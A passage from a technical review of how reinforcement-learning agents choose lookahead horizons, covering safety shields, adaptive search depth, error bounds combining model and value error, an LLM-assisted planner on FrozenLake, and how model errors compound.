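Goodall and Belardinelli compared earlier lookahead shields for their own 2023 work and found that practical limits had largely set the horizons. Bounded prescience shielding, designed for Atari games, uses the game's own simulator, so its predictions are exact. But in the worst case it has to try every sequence of actions, and even a horizon of 5 takes a lot of computation. This shield has the corridor problem even without prediction errors, because it misses any dead end that takes more than five steps to become fatal.

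Latent shielding looks 15 steps ahead. It uses a learned model that takes less computation to run, and follows only the actions that the current policy would choose instead of trying every action. The model's errors accumulate with each step, which limits the horizon. To keep the same accuracy over twice as many steps, the agent needs one-step predictions that are twice as accurate. For a model built by counting, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound on the number of trials that grows with the square of that accuracy, so doubling the horizon quadruples the bound.

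The safety critic in their own shield is a learned version of the long-run safety value, so a short simulation that uses it can in principle detect a distant dead end. How well this works depends on the critic, which has to learn about danger from data, much as a Q-function does.

### Checking for a way back

A more dependable approach is to check before every step that the agent will still be able to return to safety. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) builds on a type of shield that does this with a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before the agent acts, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there for *N* steps. If the simulation ends in a stable, safe condition, the agent may go ahead.

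This is a one-step check against a set of recoverable states, which is computed as the agent acts. The set leaves out recoverable states that only a better policy could escape from, or that the backup policy needs more than *N* steps to escape from. A small *N* therefore makes the agent too cautious. No backup policy can stop the robot in the corridor, so the shield would block entry at any *N*.

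Older shields of this type switch to the backup policy whenever the check fails, so a robot facing a moving gate may brake repeatedly and never get through. Banerjee and colleagues' shield instead searches *n* steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, using a Q-function to estimate the reward after those steps. If the search fails, it uses the backup policy.

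The planning depth *n* affects reward but not safety. Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of an intervention by "recovery regret", the average value lost when the shield picks the action. For a single state they prove that the loss is at most

$$2B\gamma^{n}+\epsilon_m$$

where *B* is the largest error in the Q-function among the states reachable in *n* steps, and ε_*m* is the planner's own error, which vanishes as it searches more sequences. If *B* stays bounded, the regret falls exponentially with depth. The proof assumes that the planner can eventually match the best sequence of all. It can't do so if that sequence passes through states that the backup policy cannot escape from, so the bound really applies to plans that stay recoverable.

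In a task where a robot must pass through openings in two rotating walls, a planning depth of 1 led to much worse performance than depths of 5 or 9. The robot learned faster at depth 9 than at depth 5 but ended with the same performance. At depth 5, it finished with an average return of 13.0, compared with −0.9 for the older kind of shield, and needed about 24 interventions per episode instead of 240. These results depend on a perfect model of a deterministic environment, which the cautious agent doesn't have.

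*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) makes the same division on small grids. The designer supplies a fallback controller and the set of states in which it can keep the robot safe. Before any move, the shield checks that every possible next state is in that set, and this one-step check provides the whole safety guarantee. A separate horizon *N* sets how far ahead the agent looks when choosing among safe routes. *N* doesn't count the next action, so *N* = 0 means looking one step ahead.

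In one test, Jin and colleagues trained a robot on an open grid and then placed obstacles across its usual route.

| Horizon *N* | Path length relative to the shortest | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never arrived | Not applicable |
| 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s |
| 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s |

With *N* = 0, the robot stayed safe but moved in a loop and never reached the goal. With *N* = 1, it found a way round, and *N* = 2 did slightly better but took about 50% more computing time. In another test, a plain shield with no planning did best. It stopped the robot at a closed gate, which happened to open shortly afterwards.

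The set of safe states is harder to supply when obstacles move unpredictably. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of either of their grids, and a robot that had to avoid them all would have very little room left.

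## Looking deeper where the value estimate is poor

Shortening the lookahead as an agent learns is easier to justify when the lookahead is used to plan for reward than when it is used to veto unsafe actions. In planning for reward, the extra steps compensate for errors in the value function, so they help less as that function improves and not at all once it is perfect.

### How lookahead makes up for bad values

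Suppose the agent knows the exact transition probabilities and also the exact value *V*\* of every state under the best possible policy. These satisfy

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The value *V*\*(*s′*) already includes all later rewards, assuming the best later actions, so an agent that looks one step ahead and takes the maximising action is optimal. A longer search would only recalculate values the agent already has.

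Now suppose the agent has an estimate of *V*\* that may be wrong by up to ε_*v* in any state. It looks *k* steps ahead, adds up the simulated rewards, and adds γ^*k* times the estimated value of the last state. (Here *k* = 1 covers only the next action, whereas the cautious agent's *H* = 1 covers two.) The simulated rewards are exact, so the score of any plan is wrong by at most γ^*k* ε_*v*. The agent may overrate a bad plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it may choose a plan that is 2γ^*k* ε_*v* worse than the best. If it carries out the whole plan and then makes an equally large mistake every *k* steps, its total loss is at most

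$$2\gamma^k\epsilon_v\,(1+\gamma^k+\gamma^{2k}+\dots)=\frac{2\gamma^k\epsilon_v}{1-\gamma^k}$$

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives this bound. Most agents, however, take only the first action of a plan and then replan. They can keep putting off the rewarding part, so their bound is weaker, at 2γ^*k* ε_*v*/(1 − γ). The table shows both bounds for γ = 0.9.

| Steps *k* | Carries out the whole plan | Plans again after every step |
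|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 ε_*v* | 18 ε_*v* |
| 5 | 2.9 ε_*v* | 11.8 ε_*v* |
| 10 | 1.1 ε_*v* | 7.0 ε_*v* |

These are worst cases. If the agent overestimates every state by the same amount, its ranking of plans doesn't change, so a longer lookahead gains nothing. Looking further ahead helps only with errors that make one option look better than another.

Lookahead can also reduce the experience an agent needs. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2020), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, studied an agent that has an exact model, starts with values that are too high, and corrects them as it acts. With *S* states and episodes of *L* steps, they prove that its total loss over all episodes is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

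$$\frac{9\,S\,L\,(L-k)}{k}\,\ln\frac{3}{\delta}$$

For episodes of 20 steps, looking five steps ahead instead of one cuts this limit by a factor of about six, although each decision takes more computation. The limit also falls as the starting values get closer to the true ones. An agent that starts with nearly correct values can lose little at any *k*, so it has little to gain from a deep search.

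This argument doesn't cover the cautious agent's veto, which has no estimate of the danger beyond the last step of its lookahead. A designer could add one, such as the safety critic of Goodall and Belardinelli, and shorten the veto horizon as the critic became more accurate. That would be a sensible version of the shrinking horizon, but it would lack the factor of γ^*k* because the veto doesn't discount danger. Suppose the critic's estimate of the risk from some state is 0.1 when the true risk is 0.4, and the robot is certain to reach that state safely. The robot's estimate is then too low by 0.3 whether the state is one step away or ten, so a longer lookahead would help only if it reached the danger.

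Planners that use a value function for reward may not have one for danger. In the safety version of their method, Sikchi and colleagues estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon but count harm only within it. To guard against model error, they use the highest harm predicted by any of several learned models.

### Choosing the depth state by state

If the purpose of lookahead is to compensate for poor value estimates, the agent should look furthest ahead in the states where those estimates are worst. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm. It builds on policy iteration, a classic method for finding the best policy when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Policy iteration calculates the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats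 until the policy stops changing. The standard version looks one step ahead when it chooses the new actions.

Their main example is a long chain of states. In each state the agent can move to the next or drop out for good, and the only reward is at the far end. The initial policy is to drop out in every state. The first round of policy iteration gives the last state a positive value. The next round does the same for the state before it, and so on back to the start.

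With a lookahead of five steps, information about the reward spreads back five states per round instead of one. But most of this search is wasted, because searches from states further back still find no reward, and states nearer the end already have the right values. Only five states benefit in each round. Of these, the one nearest the end needs one step of lookahead, the next needs two, and so on.

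Searching deeper only where the value estimate is poor can save a lot of computation. Suppose the chain has 100 states and a search of depth *k* requires 2^*k* units of computation, since the agent has two choices at each step.

| Lookahead | Rounds | Search cost per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step everywhere | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Five steps everywhere | 20 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
| Deeper only where it helps | 20 | 260 | 5,200 |

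Looking five steps ahead in every state takes more than three times as much computation as looking one step ahead, even though it needs only a fifth as many rounds. Choosing the depth for each state cuts the computation to about a quarter.

#### Two ways to set the depth

Rosenberg and colleagues proposed two variants. In the threshold variant, the designer chooses how much the largest value error must shrink in each round. The algorithm first looks one step ahead everywhere, then searches deeper in any state whose error is still too large. Suppose γ is 0.9, the largest error is 10 and the designer wants to reduce it to 6 or less. Any state still more than 6 away from its true value after the one-step search gets a five-step search, which reduces its error to at most about 5.9 because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59.

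In the quantile variant, the designer instead fixes how much computation to use per round. The algorithm might look two steps ahead in the 30% of states with the largest errors, four steps ahead in the worst 20% and eight steps ahead in the worst 10%.

Both variants need the true value to measure a value error, but the true value is what the algorithm is trying to find. Rosenberg and colleagues use a rough substitute, such as the solution to a simplified version of the task. The threshold variant needs a bound on the substitute's error, while the quantile variant needs only a roughly correct ranking of the states, which is easier to get.

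The researchers tested both variants on a maze of 30 by 30 cells with four rooms, a trap and deterministic moves, and counted the simulator calls each method made before it found the best policy. Among fixed depths from one to seven, the shallowest needed too many rounds and the deepest needed too many calls per round. The threshold variant did about as well as the best fixed depth at every setting tested. The quantile variant did at least as well, and clearly better at some settings. These runs used the true values to choose the depth. When the researchers instead approximated the values by merging blocks of cells, and counted the work this took, the quantile variant still matched the best fixed depth.

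Matching the best fixed depth is useful because a designer doesn't usually know that depth in advance. In about 90% of the maze's states, one step of lookahead reduced the error by more than the theory guarantees, so searching deeply everywhere was wasteful.

#### The deep-learning version

For Atari games, the researchers adapted the quantile variant to DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. Before each move, the agent searches one level ahead and compares the best value it finds with a reference value. It stops if the gap is small compared with the gaps in its stored experience. Otherwise, it searches one level deeper and checks again. The network has a separate output for each depth because training became unstable when values from different depths shared one output.

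These 2022 experiments compared scores averaged over five runs per game, after equal training time. The adaptive agent beat agents with fixed depths of zero to three in Video Pinball and Tutankham, and matched the best of them in Solaris and Berzerk.

The reference values came from an ordinary DQN agent that had trained for only a million steps, and Rosenberg and colleagues knew it was weak. This could misdirect the search later in training. Once the adaptive agent is better than its reference in some state, a large gap between their values may mean that the adaptive agent's estimate is good, but it will still search deeper there.

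#### Value error and visit counts

In the chain, the algorithm searches deeply in a state shortly before its value becomes correct and looks only one step ahead afterwards. The horizon in that state shrinks with learning, as it does for the cautious agent, but the average horizon doesn't have to. The quantile variant searches deeply in the same share of states in every round and only changes which states those are.

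A visit count would be a poor guide to depth in the chain. An agent that begins every episode at the start of the chain visits that state most often, so a schedule based on visits would cut the horizon there first, even though that state's value is the last to become correct. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that in Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by the Go program AlphaGo, the search gradually gets deeper as visits accumulate, which is the opposite of the cautious agent's schedule.

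Some situations also call for more lookahead, no matter how experienced the agent is. The researchers give the example of a robot reaching for an object. While its hand is far away, the robot learns very little from looking a few steps ahead, but close to the object it has to plan its movements precisely.

### Trusting the value function or the model

The maze and Atari agents searched with the true rules of the environment, so looking further could only improve their predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when an agent has to learn its model, the chosen depth could measure how much it relies on the model rather than the value function, with a longer lookahead meaning more reliance on the model. They left testing this idea to future work.

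On this reading, the cautious agent relies on its model in new states and on its value function in familiar ones. That makes sense only if the model is more accurate than the value function at the start. *Improving RL with lookahead* (Sikchi, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. The model can be trained by ordinary supervised learning, because each observed transition supplies the correct prediction. The value function is trained on targets that include its own earlier estimates, and errors in those estimates can accumulate.

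Experiments by Sikchi and colleagues on fixed datasets give some support to looking deeper where the value estimate is poor. They trained value functions on recorded data from simulated walking and hopping robots, then compared agents with and without lookahead. Both agents used the same data and value function, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning. Lookahead raised the average score by 16% with one training method and by 29% with another. The gain varied widely between robots: with the first method and medium-quality data, it was 31% for the hopping robot and only 1% for the simulated cheetah. A learned model can therefore be accurate enough to make up for a poor value function, but how much it helps depends on the task.

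#### A bound with both errors

Liu and Liu (2025), in *Look Before Leap*, express the choice between the two errors as a limit on the total loss from *k*-step lookahead:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{k}}\Big[R_{max}\,\epsilon_f\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}t\,\gamma^{t}+k\,\gamma^{k}\epsilon_f V_{max}+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^{k}\epsilon_v\Big]$$

Here ε_*f* is the model error, ε_*v* is the value error, and ε_*p* is the loss from failing to find the best plan. *R_max* is the highest reward in one step, and *V_max* is the highest value the value function can give. The factors *t* and *k* appear because a prediction *t* steps ahead can be wrong by up to *t* times the one-step error.

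Sikchi and colleagues had already proved the same inequality, with ε_*f* as the largest total variation distance between the learned and true one-step probabilities. Their proof assumes the agent carries out all *k* actions before replanning. The agents in both papers replan after every step, so strictly speaking the bound doesn't cover them.

With γ = 0.9, *R_max* = 1, *V_max* = 2 and no loss from the search, the limit is

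- 36 ε_*f* + 18 ε_*v* for one step of lookahead
- 64.6 ε_*f* + 2.9 ε_*v* for five steps.

Planning five steps ahead gives a lower limit than planning one step ahead whenever the value error is more than about 1.9 times the model error. The table shows two agents that have the same limit at one step but very different limits at five.

| Agent | ε_*f* | ε_*v* | Limit at one step | Limit at five steps |
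|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, poor values | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Poor model, good values | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The limits are useful only when the errors are this small. With *V_max* = 2 and a perfect value function, no agent can lose more than 2, but the one-step limit exceeds 2 once the model error passes 5.6%, and the five-step limit exceeds it once the error passes 3.1%. The cautious agent's initial model of its slippery grid leaves out slips, which makes it wrong by 12% to 15%. The bound would therefore be useless in a new cell, where the choice of horizon matters most.

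#### Two problems with the trade-off

Liu and Liu write that a one-step agent "is only affected by the value function approximation error", but their formula contradicts this. At *k* = 1 the sum is zero, but the next term, γ ε_*f* *V_max*, remains and produces the 36 ε_*f* above. An agent that looks one step ahead with a value function for states needs the model to predict the next state. The claim would be true if the agent knew the exact probabilities for that step. Sikchi and colleagues state this condition, noting that the standard one-step bound is the special case with *k* = 1 and no model error. The claim would also be true of an agent that took the action with the highest Q-value, since it would need no model.

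A more serious problem concerns *V_max*. An agent that earns the highest reward at every step collects *R_max*/(1 − γ) in total, so this is the natural ceiling for a value function when nothing more is known about the task. With that ceiling, the two model-error terms add up to

$$R_{max}\,\epsilon_f\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}t\gamma^t+\frac{k\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\Big]=R_{max}\,\epsilon_f\,\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

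Multiplying by 2/(1 − γ^*k*) cancels the only part that depends on *k* and leaves 2γ *R_max* ε_*f*/(1 − γ)². The model error term is then the same at every horizon, while the value error term still shrinks as the horizon grows. If the agent can always find the best plan, the bound is therefore smallest with the longest possible lookahead, however bad the model is.

| Steps *k* | Weight on ε_*f* if *V_max* = 2 | Weight on ε_*f* if *V_max* = 10 | Weight on ε_*v* |
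|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 180 | 18 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 180 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 94.3 | 180 | 1.1 |

The trade-off in the worked example thus comes entirely from assuming a low ceiling on values. Such a ceiling can be realistic, for example when rewards are rare, but the formula doesn't establish a general conflict between model error and value error. A wrong prediction of the next state matters because of all the reward that might follow from that state. If the value function can assign that state as much reward as a simulation could, the mistake can affect a short lookahead as much as a long one.

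Efroni and colleagues found something similar in their setting. When they replaced the exact model with one whose predictions could be wrong by up to ε_*P*, the extra loss was at most *L*(*L* − 1)ε_*P* per episode. This bound depends on the episode length *L* but not on how far the agent looks ahead.

These are worst-case limits, and in practice model error may well reduce an agent's performance more when it plans further ahead. But arguing for a shorter horizon on those grounds requires evidence beyond this bound.

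#### Experiments with a tuned horizon

Liu and Liu tested their method on a simulated walking robot, a robot hand that turns a block, and the Atari game Beam Rider. Their agent draws several models from a neural network that represents its uncertainty, simulates many *k*-step paths with each, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring path. They compared this agent with one that looked a single step ahead, one that looked 10*k* steps ahead, and one that ignored model uncertainty. The *k*-step agent had the highest average score over five runs on all three tasks.

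They chose *k* by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best. They kept the horizon fixed during learning and didn't use estimates of ε_*f* and ε_*v* to choose it. The results show that an intermediate horizon can beat both a very short and a very long one, but not that the best horizon shrinks as the value function improves. The comparison also favours the *k*-step agent, because it was the only one with a tuned horizon.

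The long-horizon agent may have done badly for a reason the bound leaves out. An agent that picks the best-scoring path from many simulations may pick one that scores well only because of a model's error. Such errors have more chances to occur on longer paths. This would be especially worrying near a cliff, where the highest-scoring path might come from the one model that failed to predict the edge.

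Lookahead also can't help much when both the simulated rewards and the value function are uninformative, as at the start of the chain, where looking five steps ahead reveals nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards, it was hard to score any points with planning alone, so Liu and Liu had to add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

An agent could also estimate the different errors directly instead of relying on the horizon to balance them. *UBP2* (2026) describes a planner with separate uncertainty estimates for its learned rewards, transition model and value function. The planner adjusts the weight of each estimate as it learns.

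### Planning when the policy is unsure

In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide when an agent should stop and wait for a plan. Their system, PACT, combines a fast policy, trained by reinforcement learning, with a slow planner built on a small language model. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained the policy on 100 maps and then ran it on maps it had never seen.

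To measure the policy's uncertainty, the system runs the policy network several times with a random part of it switched off. Each run *i* gives a probability *p_i*(*a*) for each action, and the uncertainty is the average difference between the runs and their mean $\bar p$:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a)\,\log\frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

Suppose two runs each assign probabilities to two actions. If one run gives the first action 70% and the other gives it 30%, the uncertainty is about 0.08. If they give it 90% and 10%, the uncertainty is about 0.37. Gavenski and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 in all their tests, just above the average of about 0.09 that they measured on a separate set of maps.

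When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the agent pauses for a limited time to let the planner finish. The language model proposes a route one move at a time, and the system simulates the route with hand-written rules to check that it avoids the holes and reaches the goal. If the route fails, the language model tries again. Once a route passes, the agent follows it without using the policy. If it slips off the route, the language model guides it back to a point further along.

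In the paper's introduction, the planner starts only when the policy is uncertain. But in the detailed description, it starts at the same time as the policy, and the agent switches to a finished plan even if the policy is confident. The threshold therefore controls when the agent waits for a plan, not whether it makes one.

The table gives the average reward for PACT and four alternatives. This average should equal the share of episodes that reached the goal. SayCan and ASK are earlier methods that ask a language model for one move at a time. ASK does so only when the policy's uncertainty is high.

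| Method | 6×6 map | 6×6 map, slippery | 8×8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SayCan | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

PACT did best in all three settings, and its advantage was largest where the policy alone did worst. It also used the language model more often in the harder settings, for 28% of moves on the ordinary 6×6 maps, 58% on the slippery ones and 81% on the 8×8 maps.

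These conditions favor looking further ahead in unfamiliar places. On a new map the policy may be badly wrong, but the model is still accurate, because the planner has the location of every hole and the rules for moving are the same on every map. The cautious agent doesn't have this advantage, because its model and its Q-values are both least accurate in new cells.

The hand-written rules in PACT's model ignored slipping, so on the slippery maps the agent often left its planned route and had to replan an average of 2.85 times per episode. It still reached the goal 93% of the time. Frequent replanning can thus make up for a model that leaves out some of the randomness, at least on small maps where one slip is rarely fatal.

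The experiment gives much weaker evidence for the uncertainty threshold itself. Gavenski and colleagues didn't compare PACT with versions that always or never waited for a plan. They write that ASK's score of 0.74 on the 8×8 maps confirms the benefit of consulting the language model selectively, but the policy alone scored 0.79. ASK did slightly worse than the policy alone in all three settings. Consulting the language model selectively was not enough when it supplied only a single unchecked move and, on its own, reached the goal less than half the time.

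## Why most planning methods look less far when the model is uncertain

An agent that learns its transition model from experience has no reliable rules for moving in unfamiliar places, whereas PACT's planner does. Most methods that plan with a learned model therefore look fewer steps ahead where the model is uncertain, while the cautious agent looks further ahead.

### How prediction errors compound

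Suppose a robot crosses a raised walkway with high railings on both sides. At each step there is a 2% chance that a floor panel gives way and drops the robot into a pit, but the robot's model treats every panel as solid. The model therefore underestimates the chance of a fall by only 2 percentage points over one step, but by about 18 points over ten steps (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64 points over fifty.

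To find the general limit, imagine the model and the real environment running side by side from the same state, under the same policy, with their random outcomes paired so that they match as often as possible. If the one-step distributions are never more than ε apart in total variation distance, the two runs separate at any given step with probability at most ε. The chance that they separate at some point in *n* steps is then at most

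$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\;\le\;n\varepsilon$$

As long as the runs match, either both have entered an unsafe state or neither has. The predicted probability of entering one within *n* steps can therefore be wrong by at most *n*ε. On the walkway this limit is 20% for ten steps, slightly more than the actual error of 18%.

Errors in predicted reward can grow faster than this, because a wrong state at one step also affects the rewards of later steps. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, prove that a simulation running from step 0 to step *T* can overstate the expected return by at most

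$$2\,r_{max}\,\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{T}(t+1)\,\gamma^{t}$$

With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a one-step error of 1%, the limit is 0.23 for five steps and 0.61 for ten.

These are worst cases, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. But ε may also increase during a simulation. A neural network that takes its own predictions as input can drift into states unlike any in its training data, where its predictions are even worse. Ni, Derman and colleagues saw this in a model of a simulated running robot (*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, 2026). The model's predicted states began to grow out of control after about ten steps. When they added a layer that rescales the network's internal signals, the predictions stayed in a reasonable range for hundreds of steps. So how fast errors compound depends on the model's design as well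 as the amount of data.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its reward.

Suppose a robot can choose between 20 routes that each succeed half the time, and it has tried each route ten times. The chance that a given route has succeeded at least eight times is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has done so is about 68%. In that case, the robot would choose a route that it expects to work at least 80% of the time, and would succeed on only half its attempts. The error comes from choosing the route with the highest estimate, even though the estimate for each route is unbiased on its own.

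Looking further ahead worsens model exploitation, in which a planner chooses a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well. The planner has more plans to compare, and each plan has more steps at which the model may be wrong. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with a maze model that ignored the walls. In such a model, the shortest route to a goal in the next room runs through the wall, and a planner is more likely to find that route if it searches far enough to reach the goal.

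If the model overrates a route that is blocked by a wall, an agent that keeps gathering data will discover the mistake when it tries the route and hits the wall. It has no similar reason to try a good route that the model underrates. Near a cliff, however, the agent may fall off while trying an overrated route.

### Shorter horizons with little data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, gave the mathematical basis for looking less far ahead when the model is uncertain. They showed that an agent with little data can get a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon, even if it has unlimited computing power. They credit Petrik and Scherrer (2009) with an earlier result for models that are inaccurate because they simplify the environment.

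Jiang and colleagues set the horizon through the discount factor instead of cutting off the lookahead after a fixed number of steps. The agent plans with a discount factor γ, but its score is computed with the task's larger discount factor, γ_eval. The planning horizon is roughly *h* = 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and a γ of 0.99 to 100.

They compare planning to fitting a curve. A curve with too many adjustable parameters will fit the noise in a small dataset, and a planner with too many policies to choose from may select one that fits only the noise in its data. A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from. If the agent knows the rewards and plans with γ = 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every state, so (barring ties) only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, the set of policies that are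 optimal for some transition model grows or stays the same. Close to γ = 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The proof that the set can only grow starts with any environment and adds a fixed probability of staying in the same state after each action. Rewards from other states then arrive later, so an agent with a longer horizon in the modified environment ranks its policies exactly as an agent with a shorter horizon does in the original. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 in an environment that stays in the same state 89% of the time has the same best policy as one with γ = 0.5 in the original. Any policy that is optimal for some model at a short horizon is therefore also optimal for some model at a longer one.

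#### The bound

If the agent has *n* samples of every action in every state, then with probability 1 − δ its loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max}+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and the right-hand term is the cost of errors in the model. Writing *h* for the planning horizon, *h*_eval for the task's horizon and *c* for the square root makes the trade-off easier to see:

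$$R_{max}\,\big(h_{eval}-h+2c\,h^2\big)$$

If we hold |Π| at its maximum, so that *c* doesn't depend on *h*, this is smallest at *h* = 1/(4*c*). Since *c* is proportional to 1/√*n*, four times as much data doubles the best horizon.

The numbers this formula gives are of little use. With 10 states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the agent needs about 11,000 samples of each action in each state before the formula gives a best horizon of 10 steps. Even then, the bound on the loss is 95, close to the maximum possible loss of 100.

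The formula also gives only limited support to the comparison with curve fitting, because the number of policies appears only inside a logarithm. Increasing the number of policies from 1 to 1,024 raises the square root by about 43%, while increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 multiplies the right-hand term by 100. The bound would favour short horizons with little data even if every policy were always available, because errors about distant rewards don't affect a planner that ignores those rewards.

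This also explains why the result doesn't conflict with the previous section's bound combining model and value error, where model error could matter equally at every horizon. That bound used a value function to account for rewards beyond the lookahead, whereas shortening the horizon here discards those rewards.

#### The experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of five possible next states, and rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each environment, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions, or 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair on average. They built a model from each dataset by counting, planned with different values of γ, and measured the loss under the true discount factor of 0.99.

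The loss was U-shaped in γ, with its lowest point at an intermediate value. This best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly all of the individual environments. Its average stayed below about 0.65 at every dataset size, which is a horizon of no more than three steps in a task with a horizon of 100.

The same pattern appeared in a search task where the planner had an exact model but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate depth did best whether the planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of sequences. A short lookahead can therefore help even when sampling is the only source of error.

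Random environments, however, are easy for short-sighted agents. Every state gives some reward, and each action has five possible next states, so the agent can soon end up almost anywhere, whatever it does. These environments have no long corridors with a drop at the end and no goals fifty steps away.

### Where a short planning horizon costs most

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, make the bound depend on the structure of the problem. They measure how much the value of the best policy varies between states, written κ, and how much the choice of action changes the next state. For the second quantity, let *d* be the largest total variation distance between the outcomes of two actions on which the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. The loss from the short horizon alone is then at most

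$$\kappa\,\frac{\gamma_B-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\cdot\frac{d}{1-\gamma_B(1-d)}$$

Here γ_B is the discount factor above which planning further ahead no longer changes the best policy. With γ_B = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the limit is 0.37 if *d* is 0.01, about 2.1 if *d* is 0.1, and 4 if *d* is 1. The full bound adds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which is also smaller when states have similar values.

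If the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next, *d* is zero and the agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Beside a cliff, both quantities are large, because one action keeps the agent on the path while another ends the episode, and the values of the two outcomes may be very different. The rule favouring short horizons is therefore weakest in places where a cautious agent has to be careful.

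Lefebvre and Durand also find that short horizons do less harm when the agent can't see the state properly. They took 10,000 random environments with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As they did so, the best policy tended to require a shorter horizon, and an agent that saw the same thing everywhere needed no horizon. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with different amounts of sensor noise. The longest horizon was best without noise, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise. This uncertainty is about the current state, not the transition probabilities, and more experience would not remove it.

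### Stopping where the model becomes unreliable

A robot may have an excellent model of one room and hardly any model of the next, so using a single horizon for the whole task wastes some of what it knows. In a small environment, the agent could set the horizon for each place based on how many trials it has made there. Ni and colleagues cite a standard result that, with high probability, the error in an estimated next-state distribution is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of trials. The table assumes a constant of 0.5 and limits the accumulated error *n*ε to 20%.

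| Trials of each action | One-step error (at most) | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 2 |
| 100 | 5% | 4 |
| 400 | 2.5% | 8 |

This horizon doubles whenever the data quadruple, as in the bound of Jiang and colleagues. It is the cautious agent's schedule in reverse.

#### Learning how far to trust the model

Xiao and colleagues instead have the agent learn how much error it will accumulate. Their agent uses short simulations to improve the targets for its Q-function. After each real step, it compares the state it reached with the state the model predicted, and records the distance between them as *W*(*s*, *a*). It then learns the expected total of these distances over the next *h* steps, much as it would learn a long-run reward:

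$$E(s,a,h)=W(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[E(s',a',h-1)\big]$$

A state whose own transitions are well known can therefore still have a short horizon if the model is poor further on. A local visit count would not show this. The agent averages the targets from all horizons up to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−*E*/τ), where *E* is the accumulated error for each horizon. If *E* is 0, 0.01 and 0.03 for horizons of 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 0.01, the weights are 71%, 26% and 4%.

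One test of this idea used a maze with four rooms and a model that was exact in three rooms but gave random predictions in the fourth. An agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn. The adaptive agent stopped using the model in the fourth room and learned faster than an agent with no model. It also did better than agents with fixed horizons of one and three steps.

When the agent had to learn the model as it went along, the plain adaptive method did no better than the alternatives. It improved only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the half of each batch of data with the lowest expected error, so that the model specialised in what was easy to predict.

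#### Measuring disagreement between models

The agent can compare predictions with real outcomes only in places it has been, so it learns little about how accurate the predictions are elsewhere. Frauenknecht and colleagues train several neural networks on different samples of the same data and measure how much the networks' predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar near the data and differ more away from it.

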